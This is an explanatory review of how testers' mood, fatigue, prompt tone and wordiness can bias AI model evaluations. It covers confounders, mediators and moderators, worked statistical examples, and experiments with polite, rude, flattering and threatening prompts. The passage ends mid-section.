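# Testers' Mood, Fatigue and Wordiness as Uncontrolled Influences on AI Model Evaluations

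## How can a tester's mood distort a comparison between models?

AI model evaluations test what AI models can do and how they tend to behave. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, governments to judge its risks, and customers to choose between rival products. Most of the models tested are large language models, which read and write text. Much of the testing needs people to type requests, try to provoke bad behaviour, attempt a job with the model's help, or grade its output. These people get bored, irritated and tired. What they write may range from three words to three paragraphs, even from the same person on the same day. Few studies measure how any of this affects a model's score.

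A tester's mood matters most when someone compares two models. If model A beats model B by five points, the gap may come from differences between the models or between the people who happened to test them, and no one can tell which from the scores alone.

### What the tests measure, and where people come in

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, define capability evaluations by their focus on what a system can and cannot do, such as solving a mathematics problem or reasoning about a legal case. Safety evaluation is a looser term. It covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives or flatters people. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) separates capabilities from propensities, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*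 (2026) sorts safety assessments by the same distinction.

A tester who performs poorly makes a model look less able than it is when the test concerns a useful skill, and safer than it is when the skill is dangerous. A propensity may have no "true" level to underestimate, because the model may behave differently towards an angry user than towards a cheerful one.

People take part in AI evaluations as users, red-teamers, trial participants and raters. Users supply messages to the model, as do red-teamers, who deliberately try to make it behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Raters score or label the replies. The framework by Carro and colleagues covers both supplying messages and rating replies, but it leaves out studies that measure what happens to the people themselves. The main example is the human-uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI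 model. In biological and chemical security, these trials are meant to measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's capabilities, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Because the trials measure participants' own performance, motivation directly affects the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that proper incentives may change that performance dramatically.

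### Feeling, tiredness, tone and length

Affect is a person's passing feeling. Psychologists commonly describe it on two scales, how pleasant the feeling is and how aroused the person is. Anger and gloom are both unpleasant, but an angry person is highly aroused and a gloomy one is not. A mood is affect that lingers without being about anything specific. Fatigue is a loss of alertness and willingness to make an effort after long work. It can accompany any mood, as when people finish a marathon exhausted but delighted. "Tester state" will mean a person's affect and fatigue while testing or rating a model, whether or not they show in the text.

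Tone is the attitude or emotion that a reader can see in a message, such as politeness, anger or worry. It doesn't always match what the sender feels. An exhausted person can write politely, and a script with no feelings can add an insult to a thousand test questions.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) shows that the tone of people's messages can differ widely from what they feel. In the study, 179 people chatted with what looked like an automated customer-service agent, though a human operator wrote every reply. Participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. The outsiders agreed with one another far more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than with the people who had written the messages (about 0.21). They mostly missed relief and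 fear. In 56% of cases, only the outsiders saw gratitude, perhaps because people write "thank you" partly out of habit.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, found a similar gap in 729 social media posts by 123 authors. Agreement between authors and outside readers, human or machine, ranged from none to fair depending on the emotion (Cohen's kappa, another agreement measure, ran from 0 to 0.45). The people who wrote the posts labelled the emotions they believed each post expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt when writing it, and over half the posts contained images. Still, both studies suggest that a text's apparent emotion is an unreliable guide to its writer's. An experiment that varies the tone of prompts therefore tests the effect of tone, and applying its results to testers' moods requires a further inference.

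Verbosity is how much a user writes to convey a given content, so length alone does not measure it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture using an AI image generator. People using the newer DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2, but nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words (48% against 49%), so the extra words probably added description. When a longer message also contains more information, comparing it with a shorter one cannot show whether the length or the information helped.

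### Four routes from the person to the score

A tester's state can affect a model's score by changing how they word their messages, what information they provide, how persistent they are, how they use the answers, and how they rate them. Not every test allows all of these effects.

| Kind of test | What the person does | Open routes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, automatic marking | Nothing during the test | None |
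| Red-teaming | Writes attacks, sometimes judges the result | Wording; information and persistence; scoring |
| Human-uplift trial | Does a task with or without the model | Wording; information and persistence; use; scoring if people grade the work |
| Rating panel | Grades or compares replies | Scoring |

The person who wrote the fixed questions may have been in a bad mood, but every model gets the same questions.

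A medical trial gives an idea of how much can go wrong in these ways. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them to name the possible conditions and decide what to do. Some worked with one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers contained one.

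The first drop, from about 95% to about 70%, happens before anyone uses the answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added further symptoms. Wording may also have mattered. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one got the advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Replies also vary by chance, so this pair is weak evidence about wording. The second drop happens when the relevant condition has appeared on the screen but the person leaves it out.

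The trial did not measure participants' moods, so it does not show whether tired or irritable people leave out more symptoms. It tests the later steps, from message to answer to decision, and shows that they vary enough for a tester's state to matter.

Small differences in testers' persistence can produce large differences in a score. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time a red-teamer tries it. Someone who gives up after 10 tries has about a 10% chance of seeing it work, and someone who continues to 50 tries has about a 39% chance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same calculation for an automated attack with 392 tries and get 98%. They object to papers that compare such a figure with one from a single try as if both measured the same thing. Comparing a model that faced persistent testers with one that faced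 tired testers has the same defect, which is harder to spot because nobody records when the testers lost motivation.

Chouldechova and colleagues also give a formula that fits the scoring route. Their subject is the attack success rate, the share of red-teaming attempts that a judge counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour. Let α be the share that truly succeed. Then

expected score = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)),

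where the true-positive rate is how often the judge recognises a real success and the false-positive rate is how often the judge sees a success that is not there. In their example two systems are equally safe, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two: the figures imply a false-positive rate of 16% for the first system and 30% for the second. Their judge can be a person or a program. If weary raters wave doubtful cases through, and one model's outputs reach the raters late in the day, the same formula describes the result.

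### Two equal models, five points apart

In an invented example, a company tests two equally good coding assistants, A and B. Each succeeds on 70% of tasks when the tester is rested and 60% when the tester is tired. The team tests A first and gets to B towards the end of a long project, so rested testers run 80% of A's tests but only 30% of B's.

Model A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%

Model B: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 60% = 63%

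The company concludes that A is better and buys it. Tiredness is a confounder because it differs between the compared conditions and affects the score, and the company mistakes its effect for a difference between the models. The error is the difference in the share of rested testers times the effect of being rested, (0.8 − 0.3) × 10 points = 5 points. If tiredness had no effect on success, or if both models had the same mix of testers, the gap would disappear.

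Collecting more data the same way makes a false lead more convincing. With 200 tests per model, the gap between models has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of nearly 5 points, so a careful analyst would not read much into a 5-point lead. With 2,000 tests per model, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the same false lead easily passes the usual test of statistical significance.

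If testers' energy instead varies randomly between sessions, regardless of which model they are testing, the scores become noisier, but neither model gains on average, and averaging over more sessions reduces the noise. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument about the people whose preferences between replies are used to train language models. They argue that raters' states average out if they are independent of one another and centred on a stable judgement, but that a lasting shift in one direction does not. And if raters share conditions, such as a miserable week on the same contract, a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent raters would. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and reports no measured effect. In the example, a lasting shift that affected both models equally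 would distort their scores but not the comparison between them. A panel of only tired testers would correctly find A and B equal, but the 60% scores would lead a company with well-rested staff to expect too little.

The company can correct the five-point gap by assigning testers to models at random. If each model had the same number of tests, 55% of all tests came from rested testers. With random assignment, each model can expect that same 55%, and so an average score of 0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 60% = 65.5%, which makes the expected gap zero. This works even if nobody measures tiredness or thinks of it, and it also balances, on average, moods, typing habits and any other differences between testers.

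Any single draw will leave some imbalance. Say there are 20 testers, 11 of them rested, and each model gets ten. A draw could easily send seven rested testers to A and four to B, which gives A a lead of 67% to 64%. With so few people, chance typically produces a gap of about two points from tiredness alone. This gap is random noise, which more testers will reduce and a planned rotation can reduce faster. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each rater graded 620 answers from ten models, about 60 hours of work, in sessions of at most 60 answers. The researchers ordered the answers by a Latin square, a rotation that spreads early and late positions evenly, so that any remaining tiredness affected all ten models alike.

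### When the model causes the frustration

In a variation of this example, the company assigns testers at random and all of them start out calm. Model B's rambling, evasive replies soon frustrate 70% of its testers, while only 20% of model A's testers become frustrated. With either model, calm testers succeed 70% of the time and frustrated testers 60%. Model A again scores 68% and model B 63%.

The numbers are the same as before, but this time the company is right to buy A. Frustration is now a mediator, meaning that the tested model changes it and it then affects the score. Random assignment does not remove the gap in frustration, and should not, because model B causes it. An analyst who corrects for frustration by comparing only calm testers will find a tie at 70%, which removes part of the difference the test was meant to find. The correction can also bias the comparison, because anyone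 who stays calm through an hour of model B is probably unusually patient and may differ from model A's calm testers in other ways.

A correlation between testers' moods and scores doesn't show whether the mood affected the scores or the conversation affected the mood. Telling these apart requires knowing which came first, so measuring a tester's mood before the first message is much more useful than measuring it at the end.

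There is decent evidence for the first half of this chain, that bad replies cause anger. In the customer-service experiment, operators had instructions to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Customers' next messages showed more anger and annoyance after misunderstandings, unhelpful replies and irony. Outsiders judged anger from the tone of the messages, and 73.5% of those they labelled as angry came from conversations with a planned bad ending. Labat and colleagues did not measure whether angry customers then got worse results.

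Jahani and colleagues measured a mediator's effect on the score, though their mediator was how people write prompts rather than mood. They randomly assigned people to image generators without telling them which one they had. DALL-E 3 users came closer to the target picture than DALL-E 2 users, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. The researchers then ran the saved DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3, which improved similarity by 0.0084, so about half of the total gain came from the better model alone. The other half came from the different prompts people wrote when using the better model. Those prompts had no clear benefit when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2.

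How much better DALL-E 3 is depends on how someone will use it. The improvement is 0.0084 for someone who will reuse old prompts and 0.0164 for someone who will adapt their prompts to it.

Published guidance does not always distinguish mediators from confounders. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a guideline on measuring participants' effort, on the ground that access to AI may raise motivation and so confound estimates of productivity. In a randomised trial, motivation that rises because of the AI is a mediator. The advice to report results both with and without an adjustment for time spent is still sound. The unadjusted figure is the full effect of giving people the model. The adjusted figure is an attempt, subject to the hazards just described, to estimate the model's effect on people who would try equally hard with or without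 it.

### Whose mood should count

A tester's state can also act as a moderator, a factor that changes the size or direction of the difference between two models. Suppose tired testers write sloppier instructions, which hurt model A more than model B. With rested testers, A succeeds 75% of the time and B 70%; with tired testers, A drops to 55% and B to 62%. One laboratory runs a properly randomised comparison with a panel that is 80% rested and finds A ahead, 71% to 68.4%. Another does the same with a panel that is 30% rested and finds B ahead, 64.4% to 61%. Both results are correct for their panels, because A wins only when more than about 58% of testers are rested. Randomising within a panel cannot determine what that share should be.

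Something similar may have happened in the medical trial. Without users, Llama 3 did best at naming a relevant condition (99.2%) and Command R+ did worst (90.8%). With users, Command R+ had the highest rate (73.2%), followed by Llama 3 (67.0%) and GPT-4o (65.7%). The margins of error overlap, so the new order could be due to chance. The two conditions also differed in whether a user was involved, not in the user's mood.

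The right share of rested testers depends on what the score should estimate, including for which users and under which conditions. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two scores is only as meaningful as comparing the quantities behind them, and a phrase like "the success rate of model A" leaves the users unspecified. If half the people who will use the assistant are tired when they use it, a panel of fresh, well-paid testers gives the wrong answer even when it treats both models fairly.

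Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, show that testing with simulated users instead of real people can produce a large error. They gave the same customer-service agent the same 165 tasks and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with 451 real people. It mostly did better with language models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The researchers attribute the gap to simulated users giving all their information at once and never losing patience. Their design cannot separate the effect of impatience from that of the other differences. Still, for an airline that wants to know how its agent will cope with passengers, 63.6% is the closer estimate, and it should include the effect of impatience.

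*PresenceBench* (2026) tests how well models respond to the user's state. Raters read a description of that state and, without knowing which model wrote the reply, score whether it is correct and whether its length, structure and pace suit a person in that state. A reply that suits the user but is wrong gets no credit in the overall preference.

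## Does the tone of a question change how accurately a model answers?

Tone is the easiest part of a tester's influence to study because researchers can vary it without human testers. They add a compliment or an insult to each of a set of exam questions and count the right answers. This measures only how the wording of a message affects the correctness of the reply. Nobody involved is actually annoyed, and researchers ask each question separately, whereas real users lose patience with an AI agent over long exchanges.

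### Encouragement and insults

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds one of 11 sentences to the end of a request. The best known is "This is very important to my career." They tested it on 45 tasks with six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on the BIG-Bench tasks.

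Both figures depend on picking the best of the 11 sentences for each task after seeing the scores. On Instruction Induction, with no worked examples in the prompt, the six models averaged 51.65% with the original prompts and 51.98% with the emotional sentences. GPT-4's score fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. The average reached 55.24% only with the best sentence for each task. This selection would produce an apparent gain even if the sentences had no effect. If 11 scores vary independently by chance, the highest will on average be about 1.6 standard errors above the true score.

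The 115% is the average of two relative gains, 17% and 213%. The 213% is a rise from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. Li and colleagues also tested truthfulness. When the prompt included a sentence suggesting another look at the answer, Vicuna-13b's true answers rose from 77% to 100%, but its informative answers fell from 32% to zero.

Insults seemed to have larger effects. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them to check the order. The English test used 5,700 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama2-70B scored 55.1% at the most polite level and 51.3% at the second rudest. At the rudest level, where the prompt called the model a scumbag, it scored 28.4%, compared with the 25%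 expected from guessing.

Before it was trained to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, the same model still scored 51.2% at the rudest level, so the training probably caused most of the drop. In a separate test of bias, Llama2-70B often refused to respond to the rudest prompts. If it also refused exam questions, refusals rather than worse reasoning would explain part of the drop.

GPT-4 scored between 73.9% and 79.1%, with no steady trend. Its best and worst scores came at neighbouring levels of politeness, which suggests that the specific wording mattered more than its politeness. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best at the second-rudest level. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that politeness sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and that it is hard to predict which.

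### Two questions out of fifty

Dobariya and Kumar (2025) later found an effect in the opposite direction in *Mind Your Tone*. They gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, ranging from very polite (for example, "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to very rude ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). Accuracy rose with every step towards rudeness: 80.8% for very polite, 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude. They ran each version ten times and found statistically significant differences between eight of the ten pairs of tones.

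The reported four-point effect amounts to two questions out of 50. An accuracy score near 82% on 50 questions has a standard error of about five points, so a different set of 50 questions could easily have changed the score by more than the reported effect.

That comparison slightly understates the strength of the study's evidence, because the study asked the same questions in every tone. This cancels much of the variation in difficulty, but the difference is still too small to rule out chance. In the most favourable case, rudeness corrected two wrong answers and spoiled none. If tone had no effect, two changed answers would still both go in the same direction half the time.

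The published tests gave much stronger results because they treated the ten runs as the sample. Repeating the same questions shows how much GPT-4o's scores vary between runs, and they varied little. With very polite prompts, for example, every score was between 80% and 82%. But GPT-4o could still score quite differently on other questions.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a standard formula. For N questions and R runs of each,

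variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ R) ÷ N.

Running each question more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs, so the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions can be reduced only by adding questions. The same is true when comparing two tones, except that the uncertainty from the choice of questions then depends on how much the effect of tone varies from question to question.

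Zhou and colleagues measured how much results varied between runs and between problems, testing 16 models on 99 programming problems with five runs per problem. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the typical model's margin of error by only 14%. Counting each run as a separate problem made the margins about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

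They also give a way to estimate how much information the repeats contain. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question, R runs multiply the variance by 1 + (R − 1)ρ, compared with the same number of independent answers. In their data ρ was typically 0.744, so ten runs of each of 50 questions would be worth about 65 independent answers rather than 500.

Ecologists have long called this mistake pseudoreplication, a term that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models. To correct it, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question, then computing the standard error from those averages.

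*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) on very polite, neutral and very rude versions of 1,446 questions in six subjects, using openings from Dobariya and Kumar's study. Results were averaged over ten runs of each question. Of 54 comparisons within single subjects, four were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law. With no correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce two or three.

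Rudeness may still have lowered accuracy somewhat. Of the 36 comparisons that involved very rude prompts, the more polite version scored higher in 27 and lower in five. This count is weaker evidence than it looks because each very rude score appears in two comparisons. The clearest result came from Llama 4 Scout, which scored 1.9 points lower on the three humanities subjects with a very rude opening than with none (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1). That difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for all 18 comparisons Cai and colleagues made on pooled subjects. Some of their other printed intervals are not centred on their estimates, so the tables probably contain a few errors.

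A very rude opening was estimated to lower GPT-4o mini's score by about one point in both the sciences and the humanities. None of the three models showed a general benefit from insults.

### The larger rerun

Dobariya and Kumar did not reproduce their first result in a follow-up. For *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a longer study under the same main title, they put the original 50 questions to GPT-4o again in February 2026. It scored 82.2% for very polite, 81.8% for polite, 80.4% for neutral, 80.6% for rude and 82.6% for very rude. Accuracy no longer rose steadily from very polite to very rude, and neutral, formerly in the middle, scored lowest.

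The significance tests also gave opposite results. In the first study, neutral prompts beat very polite ones with a p-value of 0.0024 (the probability of a gap at least this large if tone made no difference). In the rerun, very polite prompts beat neutral ones with a p-value of 0.023. So the original tests did not reliably predict even how GPT-4o would do on the same 50 questions a few months later. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name, or some setting may have differed, and ten runs done close together cannot measure that kind of change.

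The main part of the follow-up used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added flattering and threatening openings. The threats included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Tone | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 89.8 | 60.5 | 78.1 |
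| Very polite | 81.0 | 90.0 | 72.6 | 80.3 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 81.1 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 89.4 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 90.3 | 72.5 | 79.8 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 90.0 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 90.7 | 64.2 | 71.2 |

GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, answered 82.4% of questions correctly with neutral prompts and 71.2% with threats, a drop of more than 60 correct answers. The gap is about 4.5 standard errors, even when the calculation ignores that both tones used the same questions, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it.

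Google's low-cost Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, so the researchers had to compare tones question by question, which is the right test here. Compared with neutral prompts, flattery lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, threats by 6.7 and strong insults by 3.9. All three drops were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is much less certain. Its scores ranged over only 1.3 points, from 89.4% for neutral to 90.7% for threats, and the reported p-value of 0.004 again treats the ten runs as the sample. If a threat changed whether the answer was right on just 5% of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely, the difference between the two tones would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, and chance could plausibly produce a gap of 1.3.

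Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning, so that a threat makes one model think harder and sets off another's safety checks. They call this speculative, and accuracy scores alone can't confirm it.

The next experiment by Kumar and Dobariya (2026), reported in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, is a reason for caution about the large effects too. It again used 570 MMLU questions, seven tones and the same four models, but GPT-5-nano now scored between 86.2% and 87.0% in every tone, and slightly higher with threats than with neutral prompts. The spread for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shrank from 12.5 points to 3.0.

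In the new study, researchers told the models to reason step by step before giving a letter, used newly written openings of similar length, and removed as much randomness from the answers as each model's settings allowed. They also gave the neutral condition an opening, which it had lacked before. Any of these changes could explain why the 11-point fall disappeared. The step-by-step reasoning is a plausible explanation, because a model that works through the problem has a chance to recover from a distracting opening.

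The later study also used new wording. Its threat warned that the model's environment "will be wiped and permanently terminated", which is hardly gentler than the earlier threats. If one set of threats lowers scores by 11 points and another does not lower them, neither result can be generalized to all threats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a 2026 paper on measurement with language models, explains that adding questions does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt. A claim about rude prompts therefore needs a sample of rude prompts as well as a sample of questions.

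Tone still had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in the later study. With the rude opening, the model got 25 questions wrong that it had got right with the neutral one. The net loss was 17 questions, so it must have got about eight right only with the rude opening. In about 20 of the 25, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. But the rude opening also included a demand for an immediate answer with no extra text, which may have mattered more than the rudeness.

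### Praise and threats on frontier models

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tried bribes, threats and emotional appeals on harder questions and found that none reliably improved accuracy. They gave five models 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and ran each question 25 times under each of nine prompts. Some prompts promised a trillion-dollar tip, threatened to kick a puppy or used the EmotionPrompt line about a career.

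The largest drops in accuracy came from a prompt written as an email threatening to shut the model down. Two Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. An elaborate story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by nearly ten points but had no comparable effect on the other models.

Meincke and colleagues also report that accuracy on some individual questions changed by as much as 36 points in one direction or 35 in the other. They conclude that a prompt can matter a great deal for a single question even when it barely changes the average. This may be true, but the evidence is thin. If a model gets a question right half the time and each condition has 25 attempts, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 14 points. Among hundreds of questions, a few would differ by 36 points by chance.

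The most precise evidence comes from *Sticks and Stones* (Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026). They ran 28,000 trials on five frontier models of that year, using four reasoning benchmarks. Positive and negative framings, each in three intensities, were used in 12,000 trials apiece, and neutral prompts in the other 4,000. The same questions appeared under different framings. This within-subjects design matters because the question itself accounted for about half of the variation in whether an answer was right.

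The researchers set out their hypotheses in advance and compared praise with threats because two theories disagree about which should lower accuracy more. Praise should do more harm if models tend to please the user at the expense of accuracy, while threats should do more harm if models perform worse under something like stress. The difference in accuracy between positive and negative framings was 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.42, and three different statistical analyses gave the same estimate. The interval rules out an average difference anywhere near the effects of 2 to 5 points reported in earlier work on comparable tasks.

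This is strong evidence that, on average, these models are about as accurate with a nasty irrelevant remark as with a nice one. It is weaker evidence on whether such remarks affect accuracy at all. With either kind of remark, the models scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral baseline of 88.9%. Taken alone, these gaps would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but after correction for testing several hypotheses they narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05 (p ≈ 0.06).

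Narrowly missing statistical significance does not show that the effect is zero. The comparison with neutral prompts is less precise than the one between praise and threats, partly because there were only a third as many neutral trials as trials of each emotional kind. The figures imply a standard error of about 0.6 points, so before any correction the data are consistent with a loss of accuracy between about 0.2 and 2.5 points.

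Joshi and colleagues added another control after seeing the main result, so they call it exploratory, and it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. This control put a distracting but unemotional remark in the prompt, and its results supported the idea that any irrelevant text distracts the models a little. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested sentences expressing six emotions and also found only small average changes in accuracy.

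The main limitation of the 0.04-point result is that it pools five models. If praise raised one model's score by two points and lowered another's by two, the effects would cancel out in the average but still distort a comparison between the two models.

### Small models and scores near 100%

The largest reported effects are in small, cheap or old models. In the 570-question study of May 2026, tone changed the accuracy of GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by more than 11 points, and that of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by two points or less. The two Gemini models are the best available comparison because they belong to the same generation of the same family. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, Llama2-70B's performance collapsed at the rudest level, but GPT-4's did not.

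Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini is also small and Cai and colleagues found only slight effects on it. In the experiments with tips and threats, 14 of the 15 significant differences came from two Gemini Flash models, and none came from GPT-4o mini. When Kumar and Dobariya asked for step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite varied by 3.0 points and that of its larger counterpart by nearly as much, 2.5. The results so far fit a narrower claim, that some small models are sensitive to tone under some prompts and answer formats. Li and colleagues suggested instead that larger models gain more from encouragement, but their ranking of models relied on small average gains, like the rest of EmotionPrompt.

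Frontier models may also seem unaffected by tone because the questions are too easy for them. In the rerun of the 50 original questions, GPT-5-nano scored between 99.2% and 99.6% in all five tones, and Dobariya and Kumar noted that tone didn't seem to affect more advanced models. On the 570 harder questions, the same model's scores spanned 4.4 points across the same five tones, and 11 points when they added threats and flattery.

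An effect is hard to see when a model's score is already high. Threats cut GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 82.4% to 71.2%, which roughly halved the odds of a right answer, from 4.7 to 1 down to 2.5 to 1. The same proportional drop in odds would lower a score of 99.6% to about 99.25%, a difference of less than a fifth of one question on a 50-question test.

The neutral baseline of 88.9% in *Sticks and Stones* leaves more room than that for an effect to show. By the same calculation, a disturbance that lowered a model's accuracy from 50% to 45% on questions it normally gets right half the time would lower it from 88.9% to about 86.8%, which a study of this size could probably detect. But a pooled baseline can combine nearly solved benchmarks with harder ones, and the easy ones would dilute any effect. A better test of whether frontier models are robust would use questions that each model gets right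 about half the time.

### How far tone could shift a comparison

Even on a fixed test with automatic marking, tone can change which model scores higher. In the May 2026 study, GPT-5-nano scored higher than GPT-4o on neutral prompts (82.4% vs. 81.3%) but lower under threats (71.2% vs. 79.3%). In the July study, which used new openings and step-by-step answers, GPT-4o led in all seven tones.

When people write their own prompts, tone can also become a confounder, as tiredness did for the two coding assistants. Suppose half of the messages sent to model A contain an irrelevant outburst and none of those sent to model B do. If each outburst lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, the estimate for frontier models, A loses 0.7 points overall. If the outbursts were threats and the models reacted as GPT-5-nano did in May, A would lose 5.6. Tone alone is therefore unlikely to create a large false lead between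 two frontier models answering self-contained questions, though 0.7 points could reverse a close ranking. Rankings that close are often unreliable anyway. In the programming test by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

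## Is it the emotion, or the wording and length that come with it?

An angry message usually differs from a calm one in more than its anger. It may be longer because the writer adds a complaint, or shorter because the writer can't be bothered to explain. It may contain typos, leave out an important fact or demand an instant answer. Any of these differences could explain why a model does worse on the angry message, so a raw comparison of angry and calm messages cannot show that anger was the cause.

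### Three versions of one message

Suppose a user asks, "My train leaves at 14:10 and the station is 35 minutes away. When should I leave home to get there 10 minutes early?" The answer is 13:25. A researcher can send this question in three versions. The neutral version is the question alone. The emotional version starts with "I am so sick of this useless rail company." The padded version starts with "I am writing this about the local rail company." Both added sentences are nine words long.

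Say the researcher does this with 1,000 questions, and a model gets 90% right in the neutral version, 88% in the padded version and 87% in the emotional version.

| Comparison | Difference | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral minus padded | 2 points | The cost of an extra, irrelevant sentence |
| Padded minus emotional | 1 point | The cost of emotional wording at equal length |
| Neutral minus emotional | 3 points | The full cost of an outburst, including its length |

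Without the padded version, researchers would attribute all three points to emotion. The three-point figure is still the right one for a company testing how a model handles angry customers, because real outbursts make messages longer, but claims about emotional wording itself should rest on the one-point figure. Neither figure includes the effect of facts that a furious person forgets to mention, because the researcher kept the facts the same in every version.

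Each version needs several different opening sentences, as in tests of rudeness, and carefully written padding. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of emotional texts for studying language models, pairs each text with a neutral one that has the same setting, characters and sentence structure and about the same number of words. The neutral text replaces whatever made the scene emotional, such as a loss or a betrayal, with something routine.

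Badly chosen padding can itself lower accuracy. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 59.1% of exam questions right without padding. At a length of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), it got 57.5% right with neutral filler text and 36.0% with blank space. Few people write messages that long, and fewer still write the 30,000 tokens at which *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a 24.2% drop in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. But according to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred distracting tokens may be enough to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and long inputs mainly hurt accuracy on medium and hard problems.

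### A feeling stated before the question

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* compares neutral and emotional messages but doesn't test a padded version. GPT-4o wrote first-person or neutral sentences of five to eight words expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. The researchers put these before questions from six benchmarks covering school mathematics, difficult general reasoning, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations. Across the three main models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2), most changes in accuracy were close to zero.

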